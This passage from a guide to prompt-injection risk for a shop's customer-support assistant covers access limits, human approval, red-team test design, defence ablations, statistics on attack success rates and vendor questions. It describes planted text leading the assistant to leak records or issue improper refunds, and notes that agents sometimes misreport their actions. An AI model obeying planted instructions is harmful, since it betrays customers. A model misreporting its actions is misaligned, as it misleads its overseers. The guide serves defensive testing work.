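Suppose attackers plant n messages a year, the model follows a share q of them, and the application allows a share s of the harmful actions that result. The expected number of harmful actions a year is

n · q · s

With 200 planted messages a year, a model that follows 5% of them, and an application that allows every action, the shop can expect ten harmful actions a year. A model that follows only 0.5% reduces that to one, but attackers can cancel the improvement by sending ten times as many messages. If the shop removes the permission, s is zero, so the expected number of harmful actions is also zero, however easily the model is fooled.

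Confirmation works differently because people sometimes approve things they shouldn't. If an employee approves one harmful action in ten, s is 0.1. The expected number then falls tenfold with either model, from ten to one with the weaker model and from one to 0.1 with the better one, as long as the employee keeps paying attention.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts and say that a person needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow for oversight to be effective. They warn that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, and that a confident explanation can encourage people to trust it too much. The shop's employee should therefore see the original ticket, the order and the customer's earlier refunds, as well as the assistant's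 reasons for paying.

The shop makes three changes before launch:

- The application returns only the orders of the customer who opened the ticket.
- The assistant can reply only to the email address on that customer's account, without links or images.
- An employee approves every refund over $50 and any further refund to the same customer that month, and the assistant's refunds have a daily limit.

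The application enforces these rules, not the model. Replying to the address on the account also prevents someone who forges a customer's address from receiving the answer. But under these rules, employees will have to handle tickets from customers who have changed their email address.

| Scenario | Score before | Score after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compromised connector copies the records | 3–6 | 3–6 | The connector has its own access to the database |
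| Planted text makes the assistant deceive customers | 2–6 | 1–4 | It can still write a false message, but only to the customer it is serving |
| Planted text makes the assistant leak customer records | 3–6 | 3 | The attacker would also need a flaw in the application's check |
| Customers get undeserved refunds | 3–6 | 3 | Small false claims still succeed |
| The assistant refunds or changes the wrong orders | 2–6 | 2–3 | The daily limit stops a mistake from spreading |

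The scores for the employee, the thief and the embarrassing reply are unchanged. The leak is now much less likely, but it can't score below 3 on this scale while its impact is high. The shop didn't need to know the model's success rate to make any of these changes.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with limiting the damage in principle, but told ReversingLabs that companies will respond by putting more and more checks and approvals in front of their agents. An agent behaves differently each time it runs, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. Maccherone would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. His objection to requiring approval for everything is reasonable, and quick detection may be enough for small refunds, where the loss is limited, but it isn't enough for leaks, because the shop can't get the records back. The rule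 about whose orders the assistant can see also doesn't depend on predicting what the assistant will do.

The compromised connector is now at the top of the list, and a better model or a stricter refund policy wouldn't help. The shop can deal with it in the same way, by giving the connector access only to tickets and having the shop's own application fetch the orders. A malicious update could then still copy customers' messages, but not the whole order database.

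## Designing and reading a security assessment

To check that its new rules work, the shop tests the revised assistant against the top three scenarios on its original list. It runs the tests on a copy of the system, with invented customers and a payment account that moves no real money. It also asks its model provider for permission, because the provider may suspend an account that sends hundreds of attacks.

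| | Planted text leaks records | Compromised connector copies records | Customer gets an undeserved refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The support address and an ordinary account | The connector's code and tool descriptions | Ordinary accounts with past orders |
| Turns | One planted text, then a routine question from a simulated customer | None; the assistant handles 200 routine tickets | Up to 20 messages per conversation |
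| Retries and conversations | 200 practice messages, then 30 texts tried ten times each | Five versions of the connector | Ten conversations on each of 20 accounts |
| Does the tester see replies? | Only while practising | Yes, since the code can report back | Yes |
| When to stop | After all 300 trials | After all five versions | For each account, at the first success or when its conversations run out |
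| Success | A record reaches anyone but its owner | An order record reaches the tester's server | The payment system issues a refund that the policy forbids |

The stopping rule depends on what the shop wants to know. One undeserved refund is enough to show that an attacker with that budget can get one. For the leak, the shop wants a rate, so it runs every trial. A tester who stopped after succeeding on the second trial would report a 50% success rate, even if the next 298 trials would all have failed.

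### Checking what the assistant did

Wang and colleagues had code inspect the state of the system after each session because agents misreport their actions. An assistant can promise a refund without issuing it, for example, or issue one without mentioning it. SpecterOps' *This One Weird Trick* (2025) describes a simpler tool that sends a chatbot five escalating prompts and searches the replies for keywords. This is a quick way to test what a chatbot will say, but in the refund test it could count a false promise as a success and miss an unmentioned refund.

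To detect leaks, the shop gives each invented customer a unique phone number and searches all outgoing data for those numbers. The search would miss a number that the assistant spelled out in words, so somebody should also read a sample of the messages.

If the search finds nothing, the search may be broken. Wang and colleagues checked for this by running a script written to cause the harm and confirming that their code detected it. They also ran reckless agents in the control version and confirmed that no harm occurred.

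The shop can test its access rules in much the same way. It first turns the rules off and replaces the model with a script that requests every customer's orders and emails them out. The search should report a leak. The shop then turns the rules on and runs the script again, and no records should get out. The second run is probably the most valuable test in the plan, because it covers an attacker who fully controls the model, and nobody has to write a clever prompt. A few runs for each forbidden action are enough if the rule is ordinary code that returns the same result every time.

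The connector needs a separate test because its code may be able to reach the database without going through those rules.

### Turning defences off

Customers will use the assistant with its filters, rules and monitoring on, so the main results should come from that version. Turning defences off one at a time shows what each contributes. The shop might get these invented results from 300 planted-text trials in each version:

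| Defences on | Trials in which the assistant tried to send a record | Trials in which a record got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 |
| Filter only | 15 | 15 |
| Access rules only | 45 | 0 |
| Both | 15 | 0 |

The rules stop the leaks, and without them the filter would let a third of the successful attacks through. If the shop tested only the full system, it would see no leaks and might wrongly credit the filter. The filter may still be worth keeping, since a software update could break the rules. The shop should also record how many attempts set off an alert.

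If a tester writes attacks with the filter off and then reuses them with it on, the results will overstate how well the filter works. The tester should therefore send some of the practice messages to the version with the filter on, to look for ways around it.

The same tests should include honest tickets. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of injection filter and found that none did best in every setting and that results also depended on the blocking threshold. They recommend judging filters at a low rate of false alarms, because most real messages are harmless. If the shop gets 1,000 honest tickets a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of them delays ten customers a day.

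Akinrele and Gowda also cite research in which filters flagged harmless prompts containing words such as "ignore" or "system". A customer may well write "please ignore my last email", so the shop should test the filter on its old tickets.

### How many trials are enough

If none of the 300 trials leaks a record, the true success rate, p, could still be above zero. As with repeated attempts, n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

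(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the shop would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Wang and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is slightly more conservative and gives upper bounds of about 20% after 15 harmless runs and 11% after 30.

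A bound of 1% may not be low enough. At the 200 planted messages a year the shop assumed earlier, a 1% success rate would mean two leaks a year. The shop's "low" rating means less than one loss in ten years, which requires a success rate below one in 2,000. Supporting that rate with attack trials alone would take about 6,000 without a success, which is much more work than testing the access rules with a script.

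If some trials succeed, the usual 95% interval around the measured rate r is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

For six successes in 300 trials, this gives 2% ± 1.6 points, or 0.4% to 3.6%. The approximation is poor when successes are rare, so the Wilson interval of 0.9% to 4.3% is better. With no successes, the usual formula gives 0% ± 0, which is wrong, so the shop should use 3/n instead.

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent. The shop's 300 trials use only 30 texts, each tried ten times. If all ten trials of a text always gave the same result, the shop would in effect have 30 results and a bound of about 10%. It would learn more from trying 300 different texts once each, if it can write that many.

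In the refund test, the unit of analysis is the account. Each tester learns from one conversation to the next, so 200 failed conversations aren't 200 independent trials. If the testers fail on all 20 accounts, the upper bound on the share of such customers who would succeed is about 14%, not the 1.5% (3/200) you would get by treating each conversation as a separate trial.

Cisco's multi-turn results have the same problem. Conley and Chang counted attacks, but each model had only about 97 conversations. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate of 11.16% would be about 2.9 points if every attack were independent, and about 6.3 points if attacks in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together. The true margin is probably between the two.

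### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound applies to attacks like the ones in the test. Suppose one planted text in 200 always works and the others never do. A tester who picks 300 texts at random has a 22% chance of missing all the ones that work, and would then report an upper bound of 1%. That bound is correct for random texts, which succeed 0.5% of the time, but an attacker who finds a text that works will keep using it and succeed every time.

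Running more random trials is an inefficient way to find that text. An attacker who reads the replies can use them to get closer with each attempt, so the shop's testers get to practise before the trials that count. Even with that practice, a bound based on their attacks is only weak evidence about what someone with more skill or time could do.

Human testers, automated attackers and fixed tests find different problems. A person is more likely to realise that gift messages reach the model, or that the refund policy has a loophole. But SpecterOps points out that the same prompt can get a different reply every time, and a few people typing by hand can't repeat long conversations often enough to measure how often an attack succeeds.

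An automated attacker can run hundreds of variations on a person's idea overnight, but many of them may be similar. SpecterOps' prompt generator produces roughly 150,000 escalating prompts by combining fragments, so they contain far fewer than 150,000 independent ideas.

Fixed tests rerun the same attacks after every change, so they are good for detecting whether the system has got worse. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) emphasises reproducible findings. The shop should therefore save the messages, model version and settings for each successful attack, and add the attack to its fixed tests. It should hide some of these tests from the people who tune the filter, who might otherwise block those exact texts and leave the weakness in place.

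### Cisco's three proposals

Conley and Chang propose that developers publish attack success rates by strategy with every release. They would also hold a release for review if a weak spot gets more than three points worse, and review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

Reporting by strategy is the best of the three, because the average success rate can be low even when one strategy nearly always works. Reports should also include the number of attacks. Cisco ran only about 90 multi-turn attacks per strategy on each model, so a 20% success rate for one strategy has a margin of error of at least eight percentage points.

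Holding a release when a known weakness gets worse is also sensible, but the three-point threshold is too low for small samples. Cisco chose it to exceed the largest margin of error among its single-turn scores, 2.11 points. That margin is for a model's overall score on 2,006 prompts, but the rule applies to six narrower groups: the three prompting techniques and three types of content with the highest success rates.

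If one of these groups had 100 prompts and a steady success rate of 37.5%, chance alone would push the measured rate up by more than three points in about 30% of comparisons between releases. Reusing the same prompts would reduce this noise but not remove it. A three-point limit can also be far too loose, because it would allow a rise from 0.1% to 3% in leaked customer records.

The weak spots come from averages over Cisco's 15 models, and two of the three types of content are hate speech and profanity. The shop should watch refunds and customer records instead. It could hold a release after any leak of customer records, or after a rise in undeserved refunds that would cost more than it already loses to false claims.

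Conley and Chang don't explain why a 15-point gap should trigger a review. The rule flags eight of their 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate. It doesn't flag Claude Opus 4.6, whose multi-turn rate was about twice as high, and it wouldn't flag a model that failed 60% of both tests. A large gap is a good reason to check whether the two tests used equally strong attacks, but a buyer should care more about the higher of the two rates.

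### Detection, damage and retesting

A success rate leaves out what happens after the first success. For the refund scenario, a rough estimate of the damage is

damage = loss per hour × (hours until someone notices + hours until the attack stops)

Suppose an attacker with many accounts gets ten $50 refunds an hour. The shop loses $3,000 if it takes six hours to notice and stop the attacker, but only $250 if it takes half an hour. A daily limit of $1,000 on refunds would cap the loss even if nobody noticed. Fast detection helps much less with the connector, which might need only minutes to copy every record it can reach.

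To measure these times, the shop can have a tester carry out a successful attack without warning the employees who watch the alerts. The shop records when the attack began, when the first alert appeared, when somebody read it and when the refunds stopped.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends testing the monitors as well as the agents, and checking that containment works before restarting an agent. It is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of an incident covers agents that break rules without an attacker's instructions, so it excludes prompt injection. Drills for such incidents would still be good practice for responding to prompt injection.

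The shop should rerun its fixed tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions, a filter, a tool or a data source. It should also run them on a schedule, because the provider may update the model without the shop noticing. When the shop adds a tool or a source of text, or has a real incident, it should also have people try new attacks. Cost is a poor reason to skip the fixed tests, since Wang and colleagues could rerun their whole collection on a new model for $0.54 to $47.

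Attackers' methods also change, even when the system stays the same. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI, and said the proof supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act already requires some adversarial testing, but mostly from the companies that develop models. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must conduct and document adversarial tests. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

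Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The shop's assistant probably isn't high-risk.

European standards bodies are working out what Article 15 means in practice. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from May, has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red teaming, acceptance criteria and when to test during a system's life. It has no separate clause on multi-turn attacks.

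Another European standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), is already available and sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* explains that developers must test before release and operators must test again before deployment, including for manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. HackerOne, a security company, stands to gain from such requirements. Adopting the standard is voluntary, and the shop would count as an operator.

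US federal guidance is voluntary. NIST's general AI risk framework and its supplement on generative AI call for adversarial testing. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft on managing the security risks of AI. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents, to give later standards common terminology. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

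*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports on October guidance about the sandboxes in which developers test their most advanced models.

Conley and Chang say that Article 15, NIST's risk framework and NIST's cybersecurity profile don't specify whether tests should be single-turn or multi-turn. Article 55 doesn't either. A company might therefore claim to have done adversarial testing after sending only single prompts. That claim would be hard to defend if the company's own threat model includes a customer who can have long conversations with the system.

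### Questions for a vendor

A vendor might say that attacks on its assistant succeed 1% of the time. That could mean that ten of 1,000 old prompts worked when someone sent each of them once, or that three of 300 skilled attackers succeeded after a day of trying. The second result would be much more reassuring. To find out what the figure means, a buyer can ask:

- Did you test the bare model or the finished product, and which version and settings did you use?
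- Did the product have access to the kinds of data and tools that ours will have?
- Does the percentage count prompts, conversations, harmful goals or attackers?
- How many turns, retries and new conversations did each attacker get, and what were the rates after one, ten and 100 attempts?
- Could the attackers read the replies, did they know about the defences, and did they change their approach after failing?
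- What counted as a success, who or what judged it, and did anyone check the judge's decisions by hand?
- How many different attacks did you use, and what is the margin of error?
- Which strategy and which goal had the highest success rates?
- What share of honest messages did the filter block at the same setting?
- How long did your staff take to notice a successful attack, and how much could the attacker do in that time?
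- What has changed since the test, and what would make you run it again?
- May we run our own tests before we sign, and after each update?
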